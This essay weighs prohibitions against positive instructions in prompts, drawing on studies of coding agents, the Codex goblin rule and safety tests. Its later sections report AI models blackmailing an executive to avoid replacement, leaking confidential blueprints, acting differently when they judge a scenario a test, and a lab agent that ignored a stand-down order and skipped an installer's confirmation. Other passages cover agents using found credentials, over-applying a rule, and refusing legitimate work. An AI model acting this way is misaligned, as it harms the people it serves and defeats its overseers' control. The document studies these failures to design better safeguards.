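A user who wants a salty pasta without fish can write "no anchovies" or "use capers for the salt". Prompting guides often recommend the second kind of instruction, which tells the model what to do instead of what to avoid. It doesn't name anchovies, so it can't make them more likely that way, and it gives the model an alternative. But it doesn't rule anchovies out, because a recipe with both capers and anchovies would still follow it.

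The two instructions differ in polarity, which means whether an instruction tells a model to do something or to avoid something. Measuring its effect requires one more condition in the three-condition test. Write $P_{\text{do}}$ for the rate of the unwanted thing after a positive instruction. Then

$$\text{polarity effect} = P_- - P_{\text{do}},$$

and a positive value means that the prohibition works worse. In the earlier example, anchovies appeared in 5% of recipes after "no anchovies". If they appeared in 1% after "use capers", the polarity effect would be +4 points. Garlic appeared in 40% of recipes after "no garlic". "Season it with basil" might leave it in 70%, because most cooks would add the basil and keep the garlic. The polarity effect would then be −30 points, so the prohibition would work better.

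### What the prompting guides recommend

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, advises them to "tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do". The advice appears under formatting, where the guide suggests that developers who don't want markdown (the symbols that create headings and lists) ask for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of forbidding markdown. Anthropic gives no measurements to support this.

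The guide's sample prompts often combine positive instructions with prohibitions. One prompt for reducing bullet points starts with an instruction to write clear prose in complete paragraphs, then adds "DO NOT use ordered lists", with two exceptions, and a sentence beginning with "NEVER". Another example improves on "NEVER use ellipses" by keeping the prohibition and explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Anthropic also suggests removing markdown from the prompt to get less of it in the answer. This advice concerns salience, since a model may copy a style that no instruction mentions.

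OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* focuses more on rigid rules than on negative ones. It reserves words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for "true invariants", such as safety rules and required output fields. For matters of judgment, such as when to search for more information, it recommends describing the conditions under which the model should act. Its sample search prompt lists situations that justify another search, then some that don't. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*, a later OpenAI guide for ordinary users gives the same basic advice, to ask for what you want and add rules only where you need them.

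### How often developers write prohibitions

Developers regularly use prohibitions. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) collected 57,640 prompts from Python programs on GitHub and used a language model to split them into individual instructions. About 31% of the prompts contained at least one negative instruction, and 7% of all instructions were negative. These figures imply about 1.5 negative instructions per prompt that had any. The numbers are approximate because a manual check found that the model sometimes labeled other restrictions as negative. The collection also excludes private company code.

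Only 0.5% of the negative instructions defined the main task. Most restricted how the model should carry it out, as in "don't make the answers too long". One gave the same instruction negatively and positively, telling the model not to translate a text into English and to keep it in Indonesian.

Basmov and colleagues see negative instructions as evidence of the tendencies users are trying to counteract, such as wordiness and invented facts. If they are right, comparing prohibitions with positive instructions in real prompts would be misleading. Few developers would forbid a model to answer in Latin, because models rarely do so unprompted. Prohibitions would therefore oppose a model's habits more often than positive instructions do, and would fail more often even if negative phrasing itself made no difference.

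### Rules that go against a model's habits

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* suggests that positive rules are easier to follow than negative ones, but it didn't compare the two directly. This difference may be reflected in the paper's 9.3-point gap between ordinary programming rules and rules that conflict with a model's habits. However, both groups included restrictions. The ordinary rules, for example, limited which outside libraries a program could use, and none of the 247 programs broke those limits.

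Two rules about styling web pages accounted for 36 of the 47 failures. In one task, the prompt told models to use CSS Modules, which keep styling in separate files, and 17 of 21 programs didn't. In another, it told them not to write styling inline, directly in the page's code, and 19 of 21 programs did. Both rules opposed the same habit, and the difference of two programs is too small to show that wording a rule as a prohibition had an effect. The first task also required all the code to be in a single file, which conflicts with using CSS Modules, so some of its failures may come from that conflict.

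A follow-up experiment tested eight prohibitions unrelated to styling, each in nine programs written by a Claude Opus model. The model never broke seven of them, including bans on Python's standard logging tool and on a popular way of inserting values into text. It broke the eighth, a ban on the `urllib` library, every time. It made the network connection without the library, as instructed, but used one of the library's functions to split up web addresses. Compliance therefore ranged from 0% to 100% even though all eight rules were prohibitions. The model may have broken the `urllib` ban out of strong habit, as semantic pressure would predict, or because the ban covered the whole library when only part of it handles connections.

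The wording of the rules made almost no difference to compliance. Models followed 97.2% of all rules when the prompt used terse tags such as "NO TW", which banned the styling tool Tailwind, and 97.0% when it used full sentences.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examined an AI companion app in which compliance also varied within a single prompt. The developers banned poetic language and listed words to avoid. Those words were 9 to 15 times rarer per character in the app's replies than in its self-descriptions, which used a prompt without the ban. The ban also covered ellipses, yet 13% of replies contained one. Replies and self-descriptions are different kinds of writing, so the ban may not explain the whole gap in word use.

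### Telling a model to hide an answer

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to favor positive instructions. The paper studies training material produced by giving a model a question and its answer and having it write reasoning that leads from one to the other. Because the model already knows the answer, it may justify that answer instead of working it out.

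One remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues tested this instruction, a stronger version with threats, and a positive alternative. In the positive version, the model first writes a skeleton of the reasoning, a list of steps with labels such as "planning", "inference" and "backtrack". Each step describes what to do without giving the result, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then follows the skeleton to write the full reasoning.

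They measured how much the reasoning depended on the answer in three ways. The first was how many of the answer's distinctive words appeared in the reasoning. The second, trajectory anchoring, was how much knowing the answer helped to predict the next token of the reasoning:

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[H(r_t \mid Q, r_{<t}) - H(r_t \mid Q, A, r_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $A$ is the answer, $r_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $r_{<t}$ is the reasoning before it. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one next token is possible. $T$ is zero if knowing the answer doesn't reduce the uncertainty. In practice, the researchers measured the difference at five points in each text. The third measure was how much the reasoning helped predict the answer.

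The table shows scores for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. For each measure, reasoning written without seeing the answer sets the low end of the scale, and the answer itself sets the high end.

| Instruction | Shared words | Trajectory anchoring | Predictability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
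| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The prohibition slightly reduced two of the scores but raised trajectory anchoring by 5 points. Peng and colleagues explain the rise with Wegner's theory of thought suppression, arguing that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it.

The evidence for this ironic effect is weak. In a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, the prohibition raised trajectory anchoring by only 1.2 points. An earlier version of the study also seemed to show a rise on a different measure, but the effect was no longer robust after the researchers recalibrated that measure, and they replaced it partly for that reason. They also asked two language models to rate how far the answer seemed to drive the reasoning in 500 examples. Claude Opus 4.6 gave slightly higher ratings with the prohibition than with no instruction (3.59 against 3.56), while GPT-5.4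 gave slightly lower ones (4.38 against 4.48).

The rise could also have a simpler cause. Under this instruction, the model has to reveal the answer at the end, so it may build up to the answer more deliberately in the later parts of its reasoning. Testing "do not reveal the answer" without "until the end" would help separate this from an effect of the prohibition itself.

The skeleton lowered all three scores in both models, so the evidence that it helps is much stronger. Leaving the answer out of the prompt can't explain the improvement, because every condition included it. But besides replacing negative wording with positive, the skeleton added a planning stage and required the steps to leave out specific results. The experiment supports giving a model a useful task along with a restriction, but it doesn't show that rewording a prohibition as a positive instruction would have the same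 benefit.

### Prohibitions and directives for a coding agent

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from the prompting guides. They studied coding agents, programs in which a language model edits and runs software. They tested Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, with the model Claude Opus 4.6, and changed only the file of standing rules that the agent reads when it starts work. The tasks were 58 bugs that the agent had fixed in one or two of three earlier attempts. The agent passed a task if its fix passed the project's tests.

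Claude Code passed 50.0% of the tasks without rules. It passed 63.8% with rules the researchers had written to reflect good practice, and the same share with three rule files picked at random from GitHub. It passed 58.6% with rules for the wrong kind of programming and 56.9% with popular rules whose sentences had been shuffled. Zhang and colleagues conclude that having some rules matters more than what the rules contain, perhaps because any instructions encourage the model to work more carefully.

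It is doubtful that the rules helped at all. No single set of rules was significantly better than no rules, but all seven sets scored higher, which the researchers count as evidence of a real benefit ($p = 0.008$). Their calculation treats the seven comparisons as independent, although all of them used the same run without rules. If that run scored low by chance, every set of rules would look helpful. Claude Code did better without rules in the study's other experiments than in that run. It passed an average of 60.3% of the same 58 tasks over three runs, and between 68.6% and 74.3% of a smaller set of 35 tasks in five comparisons. With the 18 curated rules, it passed 65.7% of those 35.

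To find out which rules mattered, the researchers removed the 18 rules one at a time and repeated the 35 tasks. The table lists the seven rules that changed the pass rate by more than 5 percentage points. A positive number means Claude Code solved more tasks with the rule than without it.

| Rule | Form | Change in tasks solved | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't refactor unrelated code | Prohibition | +7 | +20.0 points |
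| Don't install new dependencies | Prohibition | +3 | +8.6 |
| Don't modify unrelated files | Prohibition | +2 | +5.7 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | Directive | −3 | −8.6 |
| Handle relevant edge cases | Directive | −4 | −11.4 |
| Read the existing test files | Directive | −5 | −14.3 |
| Follow the existing code style | Directive | −5 | −14.3 |

All three rules that helped were prohibitions, and all four that hurt were positive instructions. The remaining two prohibitions and nine positive instructions changed the result by one task at most. Zhang and colleagues recommend telling coding agents what not to do, which is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's advice on formatting.

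The split between the seven rules would occur by chance about 3% of the time ($p = 0.029$), but this result depends on the 5-point cutoff. The $p$-value rises to 0.067 with a 7-point cutoff and to 0.25 with a 10-point cutoff, which leaves only one prohibition and three directives. A test that uses all 18 effects without a cutoff gives a $p$-value of about 0.13. Zhang and colleagues report these checks and describe the pattern as suggestive.

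The evidence that directives are harmful is especially weak because 13 of the 18 rules were directives. If four rules had looked harmful by chance, all four would have been directives about 23% of the time. The evidence that prohibitions are helpful is somewhat better, because three rules that looked helpful by chance would all have been prohibitions only about 1% of the time.

Most of the individual effects are also small enough to be noise. If Claude Code had a 66% chance of solving each of the 35 tasks, the number solved would typically differ by about four between two runs with identical rules. Only the rule against refactoring (reorganizing) unrelated code had a statistically significant effect by itself ($p = 0.016$), but it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules.

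The study's other experiments don't consistently favor prohibitions either. One applied each rule alone to 17 tasks that Claude Code could usually solve. The ban on new dependencies, which had looked helpful before, was among the three worst rules, with four failures. But the agent also failed two of the 17 when it retried them without rules. Another experiment compared sets of ten rules on the original 58 tasks. Claude Code passed 60.3% with safety rules, which were mainly prohibitions, and 63.8% with process rules, such as running the tests before submitting a change. It passed 56.9% with style rules and 53.4% with software architecture rules. None of these differences was statistically significant.

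### Why the results can differ without contradicting each other

The coding-agent study measured whether Claude Code fixed the bugs, not whether it obeyed the rules. The agent might carefully follow an instruction to handle edge cases but introduce a new bug while doing so, which would count against the instruction. A prohibition could be obeyed and have no effect because Claude Code would never have done the forbidden thing anyway. The code-constraint study measured compliance, but didn't test whether compliance made the programs work better.

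Whether a rule goes against a model's habits may help explain both sets of results. A rule against something the model often does is harder to follow than a rule against something it rarely does, but it can change the model's behavior much more when obeyed. For example, Claude Code may sometimes tidy up unrelated code, in which case forbidding it would prevent real mistakes. It probably follows a project's existing style already, so a reminder to do so may only distract it. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that capable models have already absorbed general coding advice but need to be told a particular team's limits.

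The prohibitions and directives in the experiment also differed in content. All three helpful prohibitions limited how much Claude Code could change, while directives such as reading the test files added to its work. The tasks were narrow bug fixes, which favor small changes. The same prohibitions might be harmful on a benchmark that required a thorough redesign.

One directive had almost the same purpose as the most helpful prohibition, a ban on unrelated refactoring. The directive told Claude Code to make "minimal, targeted changes". Removing it led to one fewer completed task, compared with seven fewer when the ban was removed. If the difference isn't noise, the prohibition did something the directive couldn't. But the prohibition named a specific mistake, so it may have worked better because it was more precise.

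A better experiment would write each rule in two equally specific forms, such as "leave unrelated code unchanged" and "do not change unrelated code". Running the same tasks with each version and with neither would measure the effect of phrasing the rule positively or negatively. Recording both rule violations and successful fixes would show whether a rule failed because the model didn't follow it or because following it didn't help.

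### The goblin instruction in Codex

A prohibition can easily look like the cause of the habit it was meant to stop, as the goblin rule in OpenAI's coding tool Codex shows. The rule barred GPT-5.5 from talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The programmer Simon Willison posted its wording on April 28, 2026. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica article reporting that the rule appeared twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words.

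OpenAI noticed the model's habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025, months before adding the rule, so the rule's repeated naming of the creatures did not start the habit. The words also appeared on Arena, a site where people compare models. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena as confirming the trend in GPT models and saying that its own prompts contained no such rule.

OpenAI blames ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins on the training of its "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The reward used to train that personality tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. During training, the words became more common by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI then trained later models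 on some of the model's answers, which could reinforce the habit.

None of this establishes whether the prohibition reduced the habit or made it worse. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes the closest thing to a measurement, an informal test of five GPT models with and without the full Codex prompt. Each model answered each question ten times in each condition. When asked for a favorite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", the models chose "goblin" in 11 of 50 answers without the prompt and in none with it. When asked for a creature beginning with "G", they chose "goblin" about as often without the prompt (5 of 50) as with it (4 of 50). GPT-5.2 chose it less often with the prompt, but GPT-5.4 went from none of its ten answers to three.

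GPT-5.5, the model the rule was written for, didn't answer "goblin" to either question, with or without the Codex prompt, so these questions couldn't show whether the rule made it mention goblins less often. The creature question also included an instruction to ignore the system prompt, and a goblin is arguably relevant to a question about creatures, so the rule's exception might apply. The test compared the entire 3,500-word Codex prompt with no prompt, so any part of the prompt could have changed the answers.

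When asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without the Codex prompt and "good" all ten times with it. The prompt's instruction to avoid talking about goblins evidently didn't make the model express a dislike of them. The instruction may have had nothing to do with the change, since the rest of the prompt could have made its answers more cheerful.

In May 2026, after OpenAI had published its explanation, the TidBITS writer found goblins throughout a long ChatGPT conversation about a presentation, including a "spreadsheet goblin" and a "file-format goblin". This doesn't show that the Codex rule failed, because OpenAI describes adding it only to Codex. The writer then wrote new custom instructions that asked for a direct, factual style, forbade several verbal habits and ended with "And don't mention goblins!", but didn't report whether they worked.

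OpenAI's published command for removing the rule would allow a much cleaner test, because it deletes only the lines of the Codex prompt that mention goblins. An experimenter could run ordinary coding requests with the original prompt, with those lines deleted, and with a positive replacement such as "describe bugs in plain, literal language". Comparing the first two versions would show whether the prohibition reduces or increases mentions of goblins, and comparing the first and third would show whether the positive instruction works better.

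## Writing safety instructions and boundaries

An unwanted mention of goblins in a coding session does little harm, but developers also use prohibitions to stop AI agents from leaking documents, deleting data or installing software, where a single failure can do serious harm. In these cases, the forbidden act may also help the model pursue a goal from another instruction, which makes the prohibition harder to follow than a ban on a word the model is likely to use.

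### Prohibitions against blackmail and leaks

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes tests of 16 models in fictional companies. Each model managed a company's email and could send messages without approval. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that day. In another, a supposed rival company asked for confidential military blueprints. The system prompt usually gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. Anthropic deliberately made the harmful act look like the only way to protect that goal.

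When Claude Opus 4 had both a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement, it blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs and leaked the blueprints in 96%. Anthropic then added instructions to the system prompt not to jeopardize human safety, not to spread personal affairs or use them "as leverage", and not to give confidential information to outsiders. Blackmail fell to 37% and leaking to 75%, mention effects of −59 and −21 points.

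Prohibiting these acts by name made them less frequent, but still far too common. The two acts were equally common without the prohibitions, so their starting rates can't explain why one prohibition worked much better than the other. Leaking may have been easier to justify because it directly served the model's assigned goal and the recipient had asked for the documents.

Anthropic also ran versions with no threat and no conflicting goal. The prompts still contained the sensitive information, but no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run of one model leaked anything. A secret in the prompt was evidently not enough to make the models exploit it. Salience may still have contributed when the prompt included a threat or a conflicting goal, because the important facts were placed close together. Anthropic compares this to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun shown early in a play should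 go off later. A model may likewise treat every detail as being there for a reason, as the relevance view holds.

Adding the three prohibitions to those harmless versions would be useful because the baseline rate of blackmail there is zero. If any model began to blackmail people after reading that it must not use their affairs as leverage, the instruction would be the likely cause.

*From 8B to Frontier* (2026) repeats the scenarios with 22 models and several instructions, running each condition 100 times. The table shows how often some of the models resorted to blackmail.

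| Model | No safety instruction | With safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

The same instruction, which the study describes as "do not jeopardize human safety", nearly eliminated blackmail in some models and had no effect in others. Its effect also varied between acts. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, it cut the rate of leaking from 54% to 12%, and the rate of letting the executive die in an emergency from 91% to between 10% and 13%. If the quoted phrase was the full instruction, a general prohibition can work well without naming the particular act.

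The zeros for the newest models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also scored 0%, wrote in its answers that the scenario was a test. That could have affected its score, because in Anthropic's earlier study Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it had concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% where it had concluded that it was a test. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training a model to advise users on ethical dilemmas reduced its rate of such behavior to zero. Much of the improvement since 2025 therefore probably comes from training, not from better-worded prompts.

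### The agent told to stand down

Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, describe a real failure at a university lab that used six AI agents. The main agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and could run commands on the lab's system. When the head of the lab shared information about a new software tool, the main agent recommended "immediate installation". Another agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, objected that nobody had examined the security risks. The head agreed to wait. The second agent then told the main agent to "stand down", and the main agent acknowledged the order.

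Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked the main agent for any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The head replied "continué", meaning "keep talking", but the agent wrote "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and immediately began installing it.

The installer asked for confirmation, so the agent reran it with an option that skips that step. This installed 107 components and overwrote the list of the agent's 17 existing skills. The agent then installed a package system-wide, tried to set up account access and attempted a command that requires administrator rights, which the system refused. The head noticed twelve minutes after the exchange began and told the agent to stop.

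The agent had conflicting standing instructions to ask first about "anything you're uncertain about" and to "be resourceful before asking". The lab hadn't specified which took priority, and it had no rule about installing software.

Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the thread made the general instruction to be resourceful more salient, so it outweighed the specific order to stand down. But they acknowledge that one case can't establish this. The agent already favored the tool, had almost unrestricted access and received an ambiguous reply just before it acted. Even without seeing the thread, it might have failed to follow the order, since models handle conflicting instructions imperfectly.

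Even if the thread did trigger the installation, salience may not be the reason. The thread praised the tool and included commands for installing it, so its stance could have mattered more than the mention itself. The agent's explanations are also inconclusive. The agent first reported a technical failure caused by a missing component, and described something closer to a policy violation only in a later structured interview.

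A proper test would replay the conversation many times in each of four versions: with an enthusiastic thread, a critical thread, a thread about something else, and no thread. Running each version with and without the order to stand down would show how much the order helped.

### Rules files and coding agents

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a file of standing rules on four coding agents after publishing the hypotheses and analysis code. Three of the agents also faced situations that gave them an incentive to cross a boundary, such as having a request refused when a documented but forbidden workaround was available. In most of these situations, a separate program called a gate checked the agent's requests and blocked forbidden ones.

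The agents made forbidden requests in only 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it, and the gate blocked all of them. These numbers are too small to show whether the file helped. Because of a script error, both groups always ran behind the gate, so the study can't show how often the agents would have succeeded without it.

One result does suggest that a prohibition changed an agent's behavior. The file told agents never to use a credential they hadn't received for the task. In all five relevant runs without the file, OpenCode, an agent running a DeepSeek model, used an access token it had found in the project. With the file, it tried to use a found token in one of five runs, and the gate blocked the attempt. With a neutral file of similar length, it still used a found token in four of five runs.

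The file also caused an unexpected problem. It required a special key for certain requests so that, for example, a repeated payment request wouldn't charge a customer twice. But it told agents to implement exactly what each task asked. OpenAI's Codex CLI applied the first rule to requests where the tasks hadn't called for a key, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents lost less than 2.5 points. Codex's interpretation was defensible, because the file told agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement.

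In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured more ordinary boundary violations, such as changing unrelated files or installing unnecessary packages. They tried to improve two agents. With written permission rules, the average rate of misbehavior rose slightly in one, from 12.8% to 13.0%, and fell in the other, from 18.2% to 17.0%. Giving the agents narrower tools, such as one that can edit only a single function, lowered the rates to 10.5% and 15.8%. Selecting a few relevant rules and tools for each task lowered them to 6.1% and 12.3%.

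The written rules included general advice, such as inspecting relevant files before acting, so this is weak evidence about prohibitions in particular. It does suggest that changing what an agent can easily do works better than only telling it to be careful.

### When to name the forbidden thing

A developer should name a forbidden thing if the model is likely to produce it anyway. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Without explicit prohibitions, forbidden words were common in Taboo descriptions, and so was blackmail by Claude Opus 4. Adding prohibitions greatly reduced both. A prohibition may still fail often, but removing it would usually make matters worse.

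If a model rarely produces something, a prohibition that names it can help only a little and may occasionally backfire, though Rana's curve is only weak evidence of backfiring. A developer can consider naming a broader category or describing the desired answer instead. The evidence for this advice is weak because no experiment has compared these alternatives with a named prohibition in such cases.

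The harm a mistake could cause matters as well as its frequency. Someone with a peanut allergy should name peanuts even when asking for a dish that seldom contains them, because the model can't guess the allergy and a single mistake could be dangerous. A request for "safe ingredients" wouldn't tell the model what to avoid.

There is little reason to avoid prohibitions just because they are prohibitions. The earlier comparisons of positive and negative instructions were inconclusive, and *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) found similar failure rates for both in coding tasks. Twelve models broke 20.8% of rules that forbade something or set a maximum, and 23.8% of rules that required something or set a minimum. The two groups contained different rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

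### Conditions, exceptions and alternatives

A useful prohibition also specifies when it applies, when it doesn't and what the model should do instead. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) gives a coding agent 15 rules in this form, based on 461 recorded failures. One rule applies when a test reveals a bug in a program. It forbids changing the test to hide the bug, unless the task is to correct the test, and requires the agent to fix the program and rerun the test. The agent loads detailed rules only for the kind of work it is about to do.

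Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 tasks, each with one step designed to provoke bad behavior. The share of runs with abnormal behavior fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share that succeeded in every respect rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But the agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which it never did without the rules. Some rules evidently made it stop when it should have taken the safe alternative and continued.

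This is moderate evidence for detailed, conditional rules. The study compared them with no rules, so it doesn't show how much the exceptions and alternatives helped beyond plain prohibitions. The reviewers could also tell which runs had used the rules. Two other results support stating conditions. Models in BenchPreS misapplied fewer preferences when told to use only suitable ones, and Codex did badly when a rule's scope was unclear.

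### Limits outside the model

Wording alone is not enough when a single failure would be serious. Instructions can make a forbidden act less likely, but a program that controls the agent's access can prevent it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, written instructions affect what the model tries to do, while the surrounding program enforces permission rules whatever the model decides.

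Such a limit can also remove the mention of what it forbids. If a developer denies Claude Code all use of a tool, the program removes the tool from the model's context. A narrower rule, such as one against deleting files, leaves the tool available and blocks only the forbidden commands.

Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) recommends blocking commands with hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. Hooks still apply after Claude Code summarizes a long conversation to save space, whereas the summary could omit or weaken an instruction given in the conversation.

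Outside limits have the strongest evidence, since their effect doesn't depend on how a model interprets a sentence. At the lab, the system blocked the administrator command even though the agent had ignored the order to stand down. But an outside limit works only if it covers every route to the forbidden act. The lab's agent got past the installer's question by answering it automatically, and some agents in Do and colleagues' study could avoid the restricted tools by using ordinary file editors. Outside limits also can't detect a violation that nobody has described precisely, such as a misleading summary.

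### Comparing wordings with no instruction

Developers should also test each wording against a baseline run without the instruction. For Harness-IF, Huang and colleagues reran tasks with rules withheld to find which rules opposed the models' habits, and used existing human labels where those results weren't available. All 12 models followed these opposing rules less reliably than the full set, by an average of 5.8 points. Because the full set includes the opposing rules, the gap between them and the remaining rules is larger, at about 12 points.

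The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because a language model judged most of the results and a different judge often disagreed. But Huang and colleagues also found the gap in every model when they used only automatic checks. A model's overall compliance score therefore partly reflects things it would have done anyway.

A developer also needs enough trials to detect rare failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate:

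$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 15 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be close to 20%. After 300, it is probably below 1%. These estimates apply only to requests like those tested, so the trials should include situations where a failure is most likely or most harmful.

### An operator's rule about competitors

Suppose a phone company called Acorn runs a support chatbot and doesn't want it to promote a rival called Birch. The operator could start with any of these instructions:

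| Wording | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Never mention Birch." | Clearly identifies the rival | Prevents the chatbot from explaining how to switch from Birch |
| "Don't discuss competitors." | Covers every rival without naming one | Leaves it unclear whether switching counts |
| "Recommend the Acorn plan that best fits the customer." | Gives the chatbot something to do | Doesn't rule out recommending a Birch plan as well |

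A better version would combine the useful parts: "Recommend Acorn plans that fit the customer's needs. If a customer names another provider, use the name when helping them switch. Don't compare other providers' prices or service. If asked for a comparison, explain that you can only describe Acorn's plans."

This version doesn't name Birch. If tests without any instruction show that the chatbot recommends Birch in 30% of relevant answers, the operator should add the name. If the chatbot almost never recommends it, the general wording is probably enough. Even when the instructions don't name Birch, the name enters the context once a customer mentions it.

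The hardest questions involve several parts of the rule at once. If a customer asks how to move a number from Birch and whether Acorn is cheaper, the chatbot should answer one part and decline the other. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on requests that required them to follow several company policies in one answer. The models made errors on 33.1% of these requests.

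The operator should therefore test general questions about plans, questions about switching, requests for comparisons and mixtures of these. Counting only mentions of Birch would be misleading, because a helpful answer about switching has to include the name. An outside filter that blocked every answer containing "Birch" would block those helpful answers too.

Where the operator puts the rule may matter too. In a small experiment with nine older models, Huang and colleagues found that the models usually followed instructions in the system prompt over conflicting ones in a tool's description. The system prompt is therefore a more sensible place than a tool's description for a rule that applies to the whole conversation.

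### A user who doesn't want to hear about calories

Suppose someone recovering from an eating disorder uses an assistant for recipes and doesn't want it to bring up calories. The instruction "Don't mention calories" is clear, but it is narrower than what the user probably wants. The assistant could obey it and still call a dessert "guilt-free" or recommend a smaller portion for weight loss. It might also announce that it has left out the calories, which would bring up the subject anyway.

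Adding a reason, as in "I'm recovering from an eating disorder, so please don't mention calories", could help the model recognize related remarks to avoid. But the model might also mention this sensitive fact unnecessarily or become overly cautious about food. A user who doesn't want to share the reason can list the unwanted subjects instead.

A positive version would be "Describe food by its taste, ingredients and preparation." This avoids naming calories and gives the model plenty to write about, but it doesn't rule out a table of nutritional information at the end. If the assistant often adds one, the user has good reason to name calories in the instruction.

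A fuller request might be: "When we talk about food, focus on taste, ingredients and preparation. Leave out calories, weight and dieting, and don't point out that you've left them out." The user can add an exception, such as instructions from a dietitian. "Unless I ask" would be a simpler exception, but the user could then easily lift the boundary at a difficult moment, so the user should decide whether to include it.

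Saving the request in the assistant's memory could also make the assistant mention food, recovery or the request itself where it otherwise wouldn't have. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's memory system loads saved notes at the start of every conversation. If a general assistant did the same with this request, the word "calories" would be in the context even when the user wanted help with a spreadsheet. This risk is an inference from research on over-personalization and from the weak traces that forbidden concepts leave inside models. No published study seems to have tested it for a saved request to avoid a sensitive subject.

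The drawback of not saving the request is more obvious, since the assistant may bring up calories in the next conversation about food, and the user would have to raise the subject again to stop it. Saving it is therefore probably better, provided that the assistant loads the note only when food, health or exercise comes up. The assistant also shouldn't keep confirming that it will avoid calories, since that would remind the user of the subject even if it had no effect on the model.

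A program outside the model could also check answers about food for calorie figures and have the model answer again if it finds any. The program would need to contain the word "calories", but the word wouldn't need to be in the model's prompt. The program would catch explicit numbers more reliably than subtle remarks about weight or guilt.

To test whether the saved note causes problems, a developer could compare four versions of the assistant: one without a note, one with a note that names calories, one with a positively worded note, and one that loads the note naming calories only when relevant. Each version should answer the same requests about food and unrelated subjects. The developer could then count mentions of calories, dieting and recovery, along with unnecessary warnings and refusals. If the note that names calories works best for recipes but causes unwanted remarks elsewhere, the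 developer should keep its wording and load it less often.
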